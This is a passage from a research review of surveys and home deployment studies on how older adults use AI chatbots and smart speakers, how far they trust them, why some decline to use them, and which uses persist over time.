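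Some of Seifert's recommendations don't depend on the loop. One is that people should still be able to access essential health, welfare and financial services without using AI. Low current use already justifies this, since 92% of people aged 85 and over in the UK had not used generative AI in the previous three months.

### Benefits

Almost none of this research measures the third level of the digital divide, the benefits people get from using the technology. The surveys record how many people use AI and what they use it for, but not how those tasks turned out.

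Pew Research Center comes closest to measuring satisfaction by age, with a question about whether chatbots help or hurt people's creativity. Among users aged 65 and over, 43% said they help and 9% said they hurt, compared with 38% and 30% of users under 30. Answers about productivity and personal relationships differed little by age. Older users seem at least as satisfied as younger ones, but they are the minority of their age group who chose to use chatbots, and users can be satisfied with wrong answers.

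Digital kiosks in Seoul illustrate why rising use doesn't necessarily mean people benefit. The share of older residents who used kiosks rose from 57.1% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2025, so the gap in use shrank. But The Korea Times notes that nearly two thirds of older residents reported significant difficulty because of confusing menus and pressure from the queue behind them. They may still use a kiosk because it is the only way to order a meal. If banks and public offices make people go through a chatbot before reaching staff, older people's use of chatbots will rise in the same way, whether or not it helps them.

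Counting users can also understate benefits, because some people benefit when others use an assistant for them. In the DSIT survey, 31% of the people who gave reasons for not using the internet had someone else who could do online tasks for them. An 85-year-old woman whose daughter asks ChatGPT to explain a hospital letter benefits from generative AI but is counted as a non-user, along with a neighbour who has no such help and gains nothing.

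A survey could cover some of this by asking about a recent task, such as a benefits claim, and recording who did it, what help they had and how it turned out. Comparing users with non-users would still be difficult, because Britons with a degree are about four times as likely to use generative AI as those with no qualifications, and most graduates could have completed the claim without it.

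## Surveys and interviews: what older people use assistants for and say they trust

Older people use assistants mostly for entertainment and for looking things up. *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025), from the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, reports on a survey of 2,883 Americans aged 50 and over about their use of AI that they speak or type to. Of the whole sample, 37% had ever used it for entertainment and 30% for information unrelated to health. Fewer had used it for health information (14%), social connection (12%), creating text or images (11%) or planning something such as a trip (9%).

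These figures cover both Alexa and ChatGPT, so much of the entertainment use is probably music played through a smart speaker. The sample is one of the better in this field. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, selected people at random and let them answer by phone or online, so those without internet access could take part. Still, only 32% of the panel members it invited completed the survey.

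### Looking things up

Interviews give a better idea of what people look up. For *Unpacking Value Tensions in Older Adults' Engagement with Generative AI*, Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira (2025) interviewed 12 Americans, eight of whom used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The median age was 64, so about half were under 65. The users turned to chatbots "for the little things", and one used them to "find out things that I've forgotten". They liked being able to say precisely what they wanted.

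People can fairly safely ask a chatbot for a fact they have forgotten, such as an actor's name, because they will usually recognise the right answer and often notice a wrong one. When they ask whether they qualify for a benefit, they have no such memory to check the answer against.

For *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026), Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi surveyed 286 people in England and Scotland, nearly all over 65. Of these, 92 had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, or were carers answering for someone who did. Only 40 people used a chatbot, mostly less than once a month. Of the 35 who said why they used one, 22 did so to find information and 20 to learn something.

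Fourteen percent of respondents with a diagnosis used chatbots, the same share as among those without one. That is encouraging, but the researchers recruited people through word of mouth, social media, flyers and a service for volunteers in dementia research, and 98% of respondents already used a search engine. The survey was online and typically took about 14 minutes, so few people with more serious memory problems could have completed it.

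People with a diagnosis had more trouble with ordinary web searches. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.4 for feeling lost while searching, compared with 1.5 for the others, and 2.5 for feeling overwhelmed when deciding which information was relevant, compared with 1.7. A chatbot could help because the user doesn't have to choose between pages. The 13 chatbot users with a diagnosis averaged only 1.9 for feeling overwhelmed by the chatbot, but they had chosen to use one and may have been more able or confident than the 89 people with a diagnosis who rated web search.

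Health is the subject researchers have studied most. AARP found in February 2026 that 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question, and 62% expected to do so in the next year. *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, a study of health decisions, describes older people asking about diet, sleep, exercise and mood. Others ask harder questions, such as whether their medicines conflict. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but this result covers adults of all ages, and people can find an answer helpful even when it is wrong.

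Researchers know much less about older people's questions on pensions and benefits. The Michigan poll would count these with recipes and football scores as non-health information, although a wrong answer about a pension can be expensive.

### Letters, messages and translation

Surveys poorly capture older people's use of assistants for writing. The Michigan poll's 11% combines text with pictures, and the questionnaire offered this option only for AI that people type to, so a message dictated to a smart speaker would not count. Rogers and colleagues listed exploring, finding information, learning, socialising and entertainment as purposes, but not writing, so someone who used ChatGPT only to tidy up emails would have had to choose "other".

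The users in Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira's study described routine tasks such as editing text. For *What should AI explain to you?*, van Leersum (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 66 to 86 through three Dutch social associations in the summer of 2024. Three had used ChatGPT, for tasks including writing a review, writing a poem and finding recipes.

People can check a chatbot's corrections to their own draft more easily than a letter it writes from scratch. They know what they meant in the draft and can see whether the chatbot has changed the meaning. If the chatbot writes a whole reply to the tax office, the sender may not know whether everything in it is true or what it commits them to.

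Some non-users think chatbots are only for writing. One person in the UK survey understood ChatGPT as a tool for creating content and added, "I have never felt the need to use it". Another wrote, "I feel confident in my ability to read, assess, and formulate written responses". Both had good reason to decline writing help, but they may not have known that a chatbot can also answer questions.

None of these studies asked older people how they feel about sending a message that AI wrote, so the available evidence is indirect. In *How Older Adults Want to Use Artificial Intelligence Technology*, written for AARP, Kakulla (2026) says that older Americans are more open to AI that simplifies information than to AI that replaces something a person normally does. In the Michigan poll, 92% wanted to know whether the information they receive comes from a person or from AI. People who want to know this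 might feel uneasy about sending a friend an AI-written condolence letter without saying so, but they may not mind doing the same with a complaint to the phone company. A study could offer older people AI drafts of both and record which they send, how much they change and whether they tell the recipient.

There is even less evidence about older people using assistants for official letters and translation. Seifert suggests that a chatbot could explain a letter, translate it or draft the reply, but has no figures on how many people use one this way. The closest documented use is by some older patients in China, who ask chatbots to interpret their medical examination results. Translation would probably help older migrants most, but a questionnaire in the majority language is likely to miss those who need it.

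### When a relative operates the chatbot

In *Dialoguing with algorithms*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) interviewed the 16 Chinese patients, aged 64 to 78, at a community health centre in a large eastern city. All had at least two chronic illnesses and had used generative AI for health information in the previous month. Some used it alone, but for people with poor sight or memory, relatives or clinic staff typed in the details, uploaded test reports and explained the answers.

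Older people usually needed more than their own effort to use AI successfully. No hospital or health centre had given the patients systematic guidance beforehand, so they learned by trying things out or from relatives and friends. Eleven of the 16 had no schooling beyond junior high school, and eleven used AI at least three times a week. People with little schooling can therefore become regular users, but these numbers do not show how common such use is, because Lin and colleagues recruited only recent users and deliberately chose people with different habits.

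A helper can change both the question and the answer. A daughter who types her father's question may leave out a symptom he hasn't mentioned to her, or add a medicine he forgot. She may notice a mistake in the answer, but she may also soften bad news or pass on only the part she thinks matters. Her father then hears her version, and he may accept it because he trusts her.

Asking the father how much he trusts AI would therefore reveal little about whether he follows the advice. Privacy is also harder to judge, because the daughter may upload his test results without either of them thinking about where the file goes. Researchers studying this kind of use would need to interview both people and compare what the chatbot wrote with what the older person heard.

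### Why two Michigan polls disagree about trust

In February 2025, Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging found that 54% of Americans over 50 had at least some trust in AI-generated information, and 46% had very little or none. *Health Literacy* (2024), based on the same poll a year earlier, found that 74% would have little or no trust in AI-generated health information. Both polls used large random samples, so chance cannot explain the 28-percentage-point difference.

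| | February–March 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,379 people aged 50–101 | 2,883 people aged 50–97 |
| Question | "How much would you trust health information generated by Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" | "How much trust do you have in information generated by AI?" |
| Earlier questions | Trust in doctors, pharmacists, websites and other health sources | Use of voice assistants, home security and chatbots |
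| More trusting answers | 1% very, 25% somewhat | 4% a lot, 49% some |
| Less trusting answers | 39% not very much, 35% not at all | 30% very little, 16% not at all |

The 2025 question, unlike the earlier one, was not limited to health. People can have some trust in AI to suggest a recipe and very little trust in it to explain a chest pain, and respondents could have had either in mind. But a conference abstract by Solway and colleagues, who ran the poll, describes the 46% as distrust of AI-generated health information. Anyone who relied on the abstract would conclude that this distrust had fallen from 74% to 46% in a year.

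The questions also differed in wording and order. In 2024, people had to imagine how much they would trust AI, just after many had rated their doctor or pharmacist. Of those who had received health information from a health care provider, 76% found it very trustworthy, which set a high standard for comparison. In 2025, the question followed others about familiar products such as Alexa. The middle answers also differed, and people may agree more readily that they have "some" trust in something than that it is "somewhat" trustworthy.

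Experience also matters. In 2025, 70% of people who had used AI trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 34% of those who had not. Since 55% had used it, the overall figure is

0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 34% ≈ 54%

Growth in the number of users cannot by itself explain the difference between the polls. If users and non-users had each been as trusting in 2024 as they were in 2025, and only 45% of people had used AI by then, overall trust would have been about 50%. Even with no users at all, it would have been 34%, above the 26% found in the 2024 poll. The rest of the difference must come from the change of subject, the wording and order, or a real rise in trust within each group, and the two polls cannot separate these. The programme could find out by giving each version of the question to a randomly chosen half of its next sample.

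People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it, so the gap in trust between users and non-users does not show that trying AI makes people trust it. The "users" group also includes people who had only spoken to Alexa, and their trust may come from years of getting correct weather forecasts from it.

Older people can also trust AI moderately and still strongly prefer people. Among respondents to the 2025 poll who had used AI for health information, 47% said getting it from a person was better, 26% saw little difference, 10% preferred AI and 18% were unsure.

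In 2024, people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to say they would trust AI health information. If they act on this distrust, they will be misled by fewer wrong answers but will also miss correct ones. That would widen the gap in benefits on topics where the assistant is usually right.

Half of the poll's respondents felt confident that they could identify incorrect information from AI, but only 6% felt very confident. People who had used AI were more likely to feel confident (57%) than those who had not (41%). Users may have learned to spot errors, or they may only have become more comfortable with AI. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't ask respondents to judge any AI answers.

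People feel surer about spotting misinformation in general. In 2024, 80% were at least somewhat confident that they could identify false health or medical information. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap may exist because a chatbot's wrong answers are fluent and lack the warning signs that a dubious website may have, such as spelling mistakes or a miracle cure for sale.

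### Does trust fall with age?

*Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) reports a national online survey of 1,008 American adults aged 18 to 96, conducted by researchers mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. Average trust in AI declined with age, but the preliminary results do not include the averages, so the size of the decline is unclear. Of those aged 60 and over, 36.0% considered AI a valid source of advice and 34.7% did not trust it at all to give good advice.

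Only 28.3% of the over-60s said they had used AI-enabled technology, so at least 8% of the age group accepted AI as a source of advice without ever knowingly using it. The survey was online, so it left out people who are offline, who are probably less familiar with AI and perhaps less trusting of it.

The steepest decline in trust with age was in Poland. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, asked 1,044 adults to rate their trust in AI from 1 (none) to 5 (full). The average was 4.21 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. The correlation between age and trust was −0.76, where −1 would mean that trust fell with every step up in age. The correlation was almost the same among those who had used AI for health, so lack of experience does not explain the decline.

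The researchers recruited respondents through Instagram. One of them posted invitations on an account about AI at work, and 15 other accounts, on subjects such as fashion, fitness and travel, agreed to pass them on. In total, 101 accounts shared the survey. Only 4.6% of respondents were 65 or over, compared with about 25% of Polish adults, so the average for the oldest group comes from 48 people at most. Older people on Instagram are likely to be more comfortable with technology than others their age, so the survey may overstate trust in this group. But the account about AI may also have attracted young enthusiasts and raised the average for younger people, so the net effect on the age gap is unknown.

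The correlation itself is a reason for caution, because answers to a single question about an attitude rarely follow age so closely. Wójcik and colleagues checked for duplicate and suspicious answers and found only one identical pair, which they kept because removing it made no real difference. However, they had no timestamps or network addresses, so they could not rule out automated or repeated submissions.

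In a Japanese experiment on how people respond to ChatGPT's counterarguments, Tamura and colleagues found no significant difference in trust in AI between 56 younger and 74 older participants. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, but probably not one as large as the decline in Poland. However, 47 of the younger participants had used a large language model, compared with only 9 of the older ones, so most of the older group were judging the technology without having used it.

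In the study by Cohn and colleagues, where participants had a particular assistant in front of them, older people were no more sceptical than younger ones. The surveys that found trust declining with age asked about AI in general. Older people may have a poor opinion of "AI" from the news but a better one of an assistant that has just answered them politely. If so, the surveys would exaggerate how sceptical older people are when they use an assistant. A survey could test this by showing the same assistant to everyone in a random sample, half of them before the question about trust and half afterwards.

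### Asking health questions but keeping documents back

Trust can also mean trusting an assistant with personal information. In AARP's February 2026 survey, 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question, but only 11% had shared a document such as a test result or insurance statement with one, and 4% had connected their medical records or a wellness app. Among users and non-users together, 69% did not feel comfortable sharing health information or documents with an AI tool designed for health.

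The survey of 1,031 people used a random panel and included phone interviews, so it is more representative than the Polish one. If about 30% of respondents used AI, as in AARP's survey the previous autumn, the 41% figure is based on roughly 310 people and could be off by five or six points.

Trusting a chatbot's answers need not go together with trusting the company with personal data, though AARP describes these results as a gap between use and trust. A person can believe a chatbot's explanation of gout and still not want the company to have their blood test results. People gave reasons related to both kinds of trust. The two most common were that they would rather have a doctor explain their health (63%) and that they worried someone would share or sell their information without consent (61%).

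People can also share private information just by asking a question. Someone who types "my potassium is 5.8 and I take ramipril, is that dangerous?" has disclosed a test result, a medicine and probably a heart or blood pressure problem without uploading anything. People who refuse to share documents may already have disclosed much of their contents through questions like this.

### Reasons for not using a chatbot

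Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports the reasons Americans give for never using chatbots. Respondents could choose several reasons from a list of five.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
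| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The published figures on why people do not use chatbots combine all ages. People aged 65 and over are a little under a quarter of American adults, and 77% of them do not use chatbots, so they make up about a third of non-users. Not knowing how to use chatbots could be a more common reason among them than among younger people, but these figures do not show whether it is.

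In the UK survey by Rogers and colleagues, 46% of the older non-users had heard of chatbots but never considered using one, and 35% had never heard of them. Only eight, or 3%, had tried one and stopped.

The two surveys also measured non-users' openness to chatbots differently, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In the UK, 69% of non-users would consider using a chatbot. In the United States, 67% of non-users of all ages thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. Being willing to consider a chatbot is a much weaker commitment, with no deadline. The British respondents had also volunteered for a study about technology and had just seen pictures introducing chatbots. One wrote that, having read the explanation, they would look into it.

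Declining to use a chatbot can be a sensible decision. Suppose that a chatbot saves someone g minutes per question compared with a search engine, that checking the answer takes c minutes, and that learning to use the chatbot takes L minutes. Over n questions, learning saves time only if

n × (g − c) > L

For a person who asks few questions, n is too small to make the effort worthwhile. For a quick and experienced searcher, g may be smaller than c, and then no number of questions is enough. One participant in the UK study, a self-described "creature of habit", googled any question. This habit already worked, so keeping it was not necessarily resistance to change.

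The calculation also leaves out privacy and the consequences of acting on a mistake, which are further reasons not to use a chatbot. In 28 interviews for *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults*, Wolfe, Oh and colleagues (2025) heard worries about privacy, the effort of learning to use a chatbot, and becoming dependent on it. For people who are ill, checking a chatbot's answers is extra work on top of appointments and medicines. Lin and colleagues use this burden to explain why some patients gave up generative AI even though they thought it very useful.

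Other people refuse because their information is outdated or incomplete. The Dutch interviewees who had tried companies' customer-service chatbots disliked them, and one described being told to rephrase a question the system had not understood. That is typical of older command-matching systems, and we can learn little from it about current chatbots. Another UK participant turned down training for a different reason, saying "I just think it's money wasted on me at 80". This is a judgment about who deserves help, and a good free course might change it.

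Showing people a current chatbot working on one of their own tasks, then asking again, is a fair test of whether their refusal is well informed. After a short demonstration in the UK focus groups, one person wanted to start using ChatGPT for information that had been hard to find on Google, while others remained uninterested. If people still decline after seeing what a chatbot can do, low use is not in itself a problem to fix. One of van Leersum's interviewees wanted "the right to remain analogue", which depends on essential services staying available without AI.

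### Saying and doing

In interviews, older people often describe themselves as cautious about AI assistants. After a lesson on generative AI in *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), one participant said they would "consult my doctor first before I would AI" and would still "take it with a grain of salt". Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira conclude that even frequent users engaged critically with chatbots and did not trust them too much.

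That conclusion is about what 12 people said, and few people would tell a researcher that they believe whatever a chatbot writes, especially in an interview about their concerns. Someone who takes an answer "with a grain of salt" might check a second source, or might feel slightly doubtful and then follow the chatbot's suggestion anyway. Telling these apart would require a record of what the participants did next.

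Answers about past behaviour can mislead even when people are honest. In the Polish survey, 82.5% of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit answered "no" when asked whether they had told the doctor. Some may have answered this way because they never saw a doctor about the matter, rather than because they hid their use of AI. Wójcik and colleagues point out that they never established whether the visit took place, and 28% of the same group said they had at some time given up a visit because AI suggested they did not need one.

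Rogers and colleagues suggest that mistrust may help explain why people with cognitive impairment felt less able to use chatbots independently. Linking the two is difficult because only chatbot users rated their independence, while many of the remarks about mistrust came from people who had never used a chatbot.

The most serious gap in the surveys and interviews is that they miss mistakes nobody noticed. An 82-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment told the UK researchers that he quizzed chatbots about historical events he had taken part in. Sometimes the account was wrong, and the chatbot apologised when he corrected it. He said that if he had not been there, "I would have believed everything the machine told me". He could describe these errors because he remembered the events. If the chatbot also misled him about his medicines or his pension without his noticing, he could not have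 told the researchers.

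## Home deployments: which uses last after the novelty fades

Home deployments combine interviews with a record of what people did. Researchers install an assistant, usually a smart speaker, in a person's home, show them how it works and leave it there for weeks or months. The manufacturer's servers log the commands the speaker picked up. The researchers sort these commands by purpose, count them each week and interview the person occasionally to learn why the counts changed.

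### Novelty, learning, prompting and drop-out

If an early burst of use comes from novelty, it should fall quickly at first and then level off. Call the level at which use settles s, the extra use at the start n, and the time over which the extra fades τ (tau). Weekly use after t weeks is then

u(t) = s + n × e^(−t/τ)

Whether a use lasts depends on the level it settles at after the novelty fades, and researchers can estimate that level only if they keep logging until use has almost stopped changing. Each kind of use changes at its own rate and in its own direction, so total use can fall while one habit grows.

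As people learn to use the speaker, they may give more commands because they discover features such as the timer, or fewer because they learn the right phrase and stop repeating themselves. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to mark failed and repeated commands in the log and ask people about them.

Researchers also prompt use without meaning to. A weekly phone call reminds people that the speaker is there, and some will use it to have something to report. If the calls stop late in a study, when novelty would be wearing off anyway, either change could explain a drop in use. Stopping the calls at a different, randomly chosen time for each person would separate the two effects.

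Drop-out makes average use look higher than it is. Suppose ten people receive a speaker, and after two months five have stopped using it and left the study, while the other five each use it 20 times a week. Counting only those who remain gives an average of 20 uses a week, but the average for everyone who received a speaker is 10.

### Three weeks with seven infrequent technology users

Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2019), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, put an Amazon Echo Dot in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83. None had used a voice assistant before, and all used a computer, phone or tablet less than once a day. Five had no education beyond high school. An eighth person left after a week because they could not find time for the interviews.

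Each participant got a tutorial, a printed list of things to say to the speaker and a free music subscription. The researchers interviewed participants weekly and used an automated call every evening to ask what they had done with the speaker that day. They automated the calls so that people would feel less obliged to use the device. Participants answered 16 of the 18 calls on average.

Pradhan and colleagues removed 998 of the 4,150 log entries because they contained only the wake word "Alexa". They also removed garbled entries, commands to stop, and moves within a game. This left 1,049 commands, so a count of raw entries would have been about four times as high.

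| Commands from all seven people | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All purposes | 418 | 351 | 280 |
| Finding information | 146 | 119 | 101 |
| Playing music | 100 | 31 | 8 |
| Casual conversation | 48 | 55 | 40 |
| Checking the weather | 35 | 37 | 31 |
| Grocery lists | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| Added apps ("skills") | 1 | 71 | 38 |

(The paper prints 109 information requests for week 3, but its total of 366 and its percentages both give 101.)

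Use fell by a third in two weeks, from about 60 commands per person to 50 and then 40. When novelty wears off, the drop gets smaller each week, but here it stayed at about 10 commands, a rate at which use would have reached zero by week seven. Because the decline had not slowed, three weeks of data cannot show where use would have settled. The paper reports the decline as statistically significant, but the counts are better evidence than its test, because the reported statistic of 15.86 exceeds 14, the maximum possible for seven people over three weeks.

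Ten apps that the researchers installed after the first week, including quiz games and recipes, also make the fall in use look smaller. Use of these apps nearly halved within a week. Without them, the weekly totals fell by 42%, from 417 to 280 and then 242.

Music accounts for two thirds of the total drop in commands. One man said he had been curious to see what the speaker could do, and requesting song after song is a natural way to find out. But listening probably fell less than the number of commands did, because one request can start an hour of music. The same man was still playing music in the third week, and a woman had stopped using her radio and listened on the speaker instead.

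The abstract describes use for finding information as consistent. Its share of commands was steady, at 35%, 34% and 36% in the three weeks, but the number of requests fell by 31% as total use declined. Looking things up may have lasted better than music because these people had few other easy ways to do it. Before the study, six of the seven asked relatives or other people, and four used phone books. One woman's grandchildren got frustrated when she asked them the same thing twice. Another participant said that without the speaker she might just "forget" her question, because she was so slow on a computer.

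Health was the most common subject, with 16% of the 366 requests, and six of the seven participants asked about it. They asked about diabetes, healthy blood pressure and medicines such as prednisone and Prozac. People cannot easily check such answers, and the participants differed in how much they wanted to. One trusted Alexa more than she trusted other people and quoted it to win an argument with a friend about a celebrity. Another meant to compare Alexa's answers with what she found on her computer, but the computer needed repair and she never made the comparison. She also used Alexa to check her doctor's advice on diabetes, reasoning that if a second source agreed, "it must be true".

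All seven participants had expected reminders to be useful, but they set only 26 in three weeks, 18 of them in the first week. The count alone is weak evidence of low use, since a single command can set a reminder that repeats every day, but in interviews five of the seven said they did not find reminders or alarms reliable. Some pointed out that they had to be in the room to hear them, or that the power or the internet might fail. One man would not put his "life in the hands of a machine" and used Alexa only as a backup for important appointments.

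A woman whose short-term memory was getting worse instead doubted herself, because she forgot to set reminders. The one time she tried, she asked Alexa to tell her when it was six o'clock, and it did not recognise this as a reminder because she had left out the word "remind". She liked the idea of her daughters or her doctor setting reminders for her remotely.

The use of grocery lists, by contrast, nearly doubled in the third week. One participant told the speaker each item as she thought of it, then wrote the list down before going to the shop. Forgetting an item does little harm, so people can build this habit without relying on the speaker for anything important.

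### What people still do after months

Music use seems to hold up better in longer studies. *Longitudinal Coadaptation of Older Adults With Wearables and Voice-Activated Virtual Assistants*, a review of research on how people and devices adjust to each other, summarises a 16-week study by Kim and Choudhury (2021). They gave 12 older people a Google Home Mini each, collected the logs and interviewed them every two weeks. The participants mainly used the device for music, information, casual conversation, and checking the time and weather.

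The benefits participants described changed as they gained experience. Early on they struggled with errors and an unfamiliar device. Later they valued its simplicity, not having to touch anything, not worrying about making mistakes, and a kind of digital companionship. A three-week study would have recorded mostly the early problems. But a researcher asked participants about the speaker every fortnight, which may have kept some of them using it.

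For *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers*, Chang, Sheng and Gu (2024) interviewed 20 people in Shanghai, aged 61 to 77, who had used a speaker at home for six months to three years. The researchers had not supplied the speakers. Almost all the participants played music, and one woman chose songs for her square dancing. Many used medication reminders, which the seven people with Echo Dots had barely begun to use.

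Reminders may have lasted in Shanghai for two reasons. Relatives helped set them up, so users did not have to remember to do it, and people fitted the speaker into an existing routine. One woman kept hers in the corner of the kitchen beside her medicine box, because she had to go there for water to take her pills.

Households where one person has mild cognitive impairment divide the work in the same way. Zubatiy and colleagues placed Google speakers in the homes of 26 pairs, each a person with the condition and their carer, for ten weeks at a time. Both partners mostly used the speakers for simple things such as entertainment. The carers did most of the setup for reminders and calendar entries, and some felt relieved once these were running. A log can show no spoken requests from the person with the impairment even if the speaker reminds them of every appointment.

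Chang and colleagues' study cannot show how many buyers stop using their assistants within six months, because it included only people who had kept using them. It does show that people can keep using an assistant without much technical skill, since 11 of the 20 participants still scored as novices on a questionnaire.

### Why owners limit or abandon their speakers

To learn why people stop using an assistant, researchers need to talk to those who have owned one long enough for the novelty to fade. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond (2020), in *Alexa is a Toy*, held eight focus groups with 38 residents of a retirement community, 36 of whom had owned an Amazon Echo for at least a year. One of the main reasons participants used it less or gave it up was that they had trouble finding anything valuable to do with it.

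Failed attempts discourage people too, especially those without an established habit. Quinn, Ransom and colleagues ran an exercise programme on Google Nest Mini speakers for people aged 65 and over (*Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of Smart Speakers in Behavioral Intervention Research*, 2024). When the programme twice failed to respond to one participant, she decided, "I'm not going to do exercises today". People who used the speaker only for exercise, or only occasionally, were more likely to give up after a failure than those who also used it for timers, jokes and the weather.

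The trial also shows how hard it is to tell whether use falls because the novelty fades or because the prompting stops. For six weeks a researcher phoned each participant weekly, helped with problems and set an exercise goal for the coming week. There were no calls for the next four weeks. According to the logs, people started the programme 10.2 times on average in the first period and 4.9 times in the second.

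The first period lasted six weeks and the second only four, so the weekly average fell by just over a quarter, from 1.7 (10.2 ÷ 6) to 1.2 (4.9 ÷ 4). Since the calls ended for everyone at the same time, the drop could come from fading novelty, the missing calls or both. Feeling observed may also have mattered. One participant compared the speaker to Big Brother and thought it would "know" if she skipped a session.

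The average also hides large differences between participants. The researchers had asked for at least three sessions a week, but about half the participants did fewer than one. One person exercised with the speaker every day and accounted for more than a quarter of all starts in the first period and more than a third in the second. Among the others, the average fell from 1.3 starts a week in the first period to 0.8 in the second, or by 38%.

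These figures come from 16 of the 24 people Quinn and colleagues enrolled, because six left and two had no usable log. If the six who left did not use the programme in the last four weeks, including them lowers the weekly average for that period from 1.2 to 0.9. But the log may understate how much people exercised, because some carried on from the printed instructions when the speaker or its internet connection failed.

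Participants' stated intention to keep using the speaker fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, which was not a statistically significant change. Their ratings of its usefulness fell more, from 5.8 to 5.0, so measuring only intentions would have understated the decline.

### Losing the internet connection

Some people stop using a speaker they still want. In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being*, McCloud, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave speakers to 39 people who lived alone in a subsidised housing complex for older people in Georgia, USA. Most had an income below $15,000 a year, and thirteen said they sometimes or often ran out of food and could not afford more.

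After three months, 15 said they used the speaker daily and another 15 several times a week. These figures are self-reported, since the researchers had not yet analysed the logs they collected. At the end, 28 of the 39 kept the speaker.

Among the 17 people who had no internet at home before the study, nine (53%) kept it. The other 19 who kept it must come from the 22 who were already connected, a rate of 86%. With groups this small, a difference of this size would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Earlier internet access made no significant difference to how often people used the speaker or how easy they found it, so the two groups seem to have got on with it about equally well until someone had to pay for the connection.

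The reasons people gave for stopping support this reading. The internet played a part in six of the 11 cases. Three people could not maintain their connection after the study ended, one had trouble with the provider and lost interest, and two did not want to keep a connection, one because they had no other device and the other because of little use. Among the others, one worried about privacy, one could not hear the speaker well, and one had bought a tablet and preferred it. Only some of these people had tired of the speaker, but in a usage log they would look the same as those who could not pay for internet access.

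The gap in access can reopen after people have learned to use a device, because even a cheap speaker needs a monthly internet subscription. A programme that pays for three months of internet will look more successful in the third month than in the fourth, when the payments have stopped.

McCloud and colleagues also gave participants a great deal of help. Staff phoned every week, held three workshops and sent newsletters suggesting new uses, with an emphasis on health. Perhaps because of the newsletters, 21 people had used the speaker for health in some way, but only nine agreed that it helped with their health or nutrition. Every respondent had asked about the weather, and 34 had played music.

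### A companion or a box with information

Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, went back to the interviews with the seven infrequent technology users to find out what they thought Alexa was. The same participant could treat the speaker as human-like while talking to it and as an object later. It seemed more human when it responded well and when the person felt lonely or wanted company. How long they had owned it and where it stood in the house also affected how human it seemed.

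Casual remarks such as "good morning" and "thank you" made up 14% of participants' commands to Alexa and lasted much better than music requests. People are polite out of habit, so these remarks do not prove that anyone saw Alexa as a friend. One woman avoided talking to it in front of others in case they thought she was crazy.

A 73-year-old man in Shanghai called his speaker a "well-behaved little girl, just like my granddaughter". He sometimes asked it questions he already knew the answers to, for fun and out of curiosity about how it would reply. This is also a good way to find out when an assistant is wrong.

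Older adults were more likely to value a smart speaker as a voice in the home than to say it eased their loneliness. In the Georgia housing complex, 19 of 39 people agreed that the speaker gave them another voice to talk to, but only nine said it made them feel less lonely. *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (Tang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 13 people living alone who had an Echo Dot for eight weeks. They liked its greetings and jokes, which one participant called "signs of life", but 12 of the 13 reported no change in their sense of social connection.

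Their average score on the loneliness questionnaire nevertheless improved from 6.6 to 7.9, on a scale from 3 (most lonely) to 9 (least lonely). Tang and colleagues rightly do not claim that the speaker caused this. The study had no comparison group, and participants had two home visits and a check-in every week from researchers. Eight weeks of regular human contact could have raised the score on its own.

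### Deployments in 2026

All the long-term findings so far come from the older, command-matching assistants. Someone who gave up because Alexa did not recognise an unusual phrase might succeed with Alexa+, but would still need an internet connection and a reason to use it.

In a study Tang and colleagues published in 2026, 11 of the 13 participants had made an Echo Dot part of their daily routine after eight weeks, mostly for alarms, reminders, weather, music, timers and grocery lists. Although the paper is recent, the speakers ran an older kind of assistant that needed exact phrases. One woman discovered that "cancel the alarm" deleted her repeating alarm for good, whereas "turn off the alarm" only stopped it ringing.

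Some participants were still learning to use the speaker. One said that "in the last few weeks is when I have really gotten into using it" and thought people her age might need longer. A two-week trial would have covered only her difficult start, before the habit formed. Because Tang and colleagues report interviews rather than logs, they cannot show how many people were using the speaker more by the end and how many were using it less.

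*Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time* (Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reports on an ongoing six-month study of 20 Canadians using Google Nest Hubs, which are speakers with a screen. The abstract covers the first month and does not specify whether the assistant used a language model. Participants averaged 188 requests each, or about six a day, mainly for entertainment, reminders and timers, and the weather.

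Few participants made close to the average number of requests. The standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, was 324 requests, much larger than the average. Since nobody can make fewer than zero requests, this means that a few people used the assistant constantly and most used it far less. The abstract gives a range of 14 to 277 requests, which must be a mistake, because numbers within that range cannot vary so widely. One month is also too short to show which of these people will stop using the assistant. The remaining five months of logs should be more informative.

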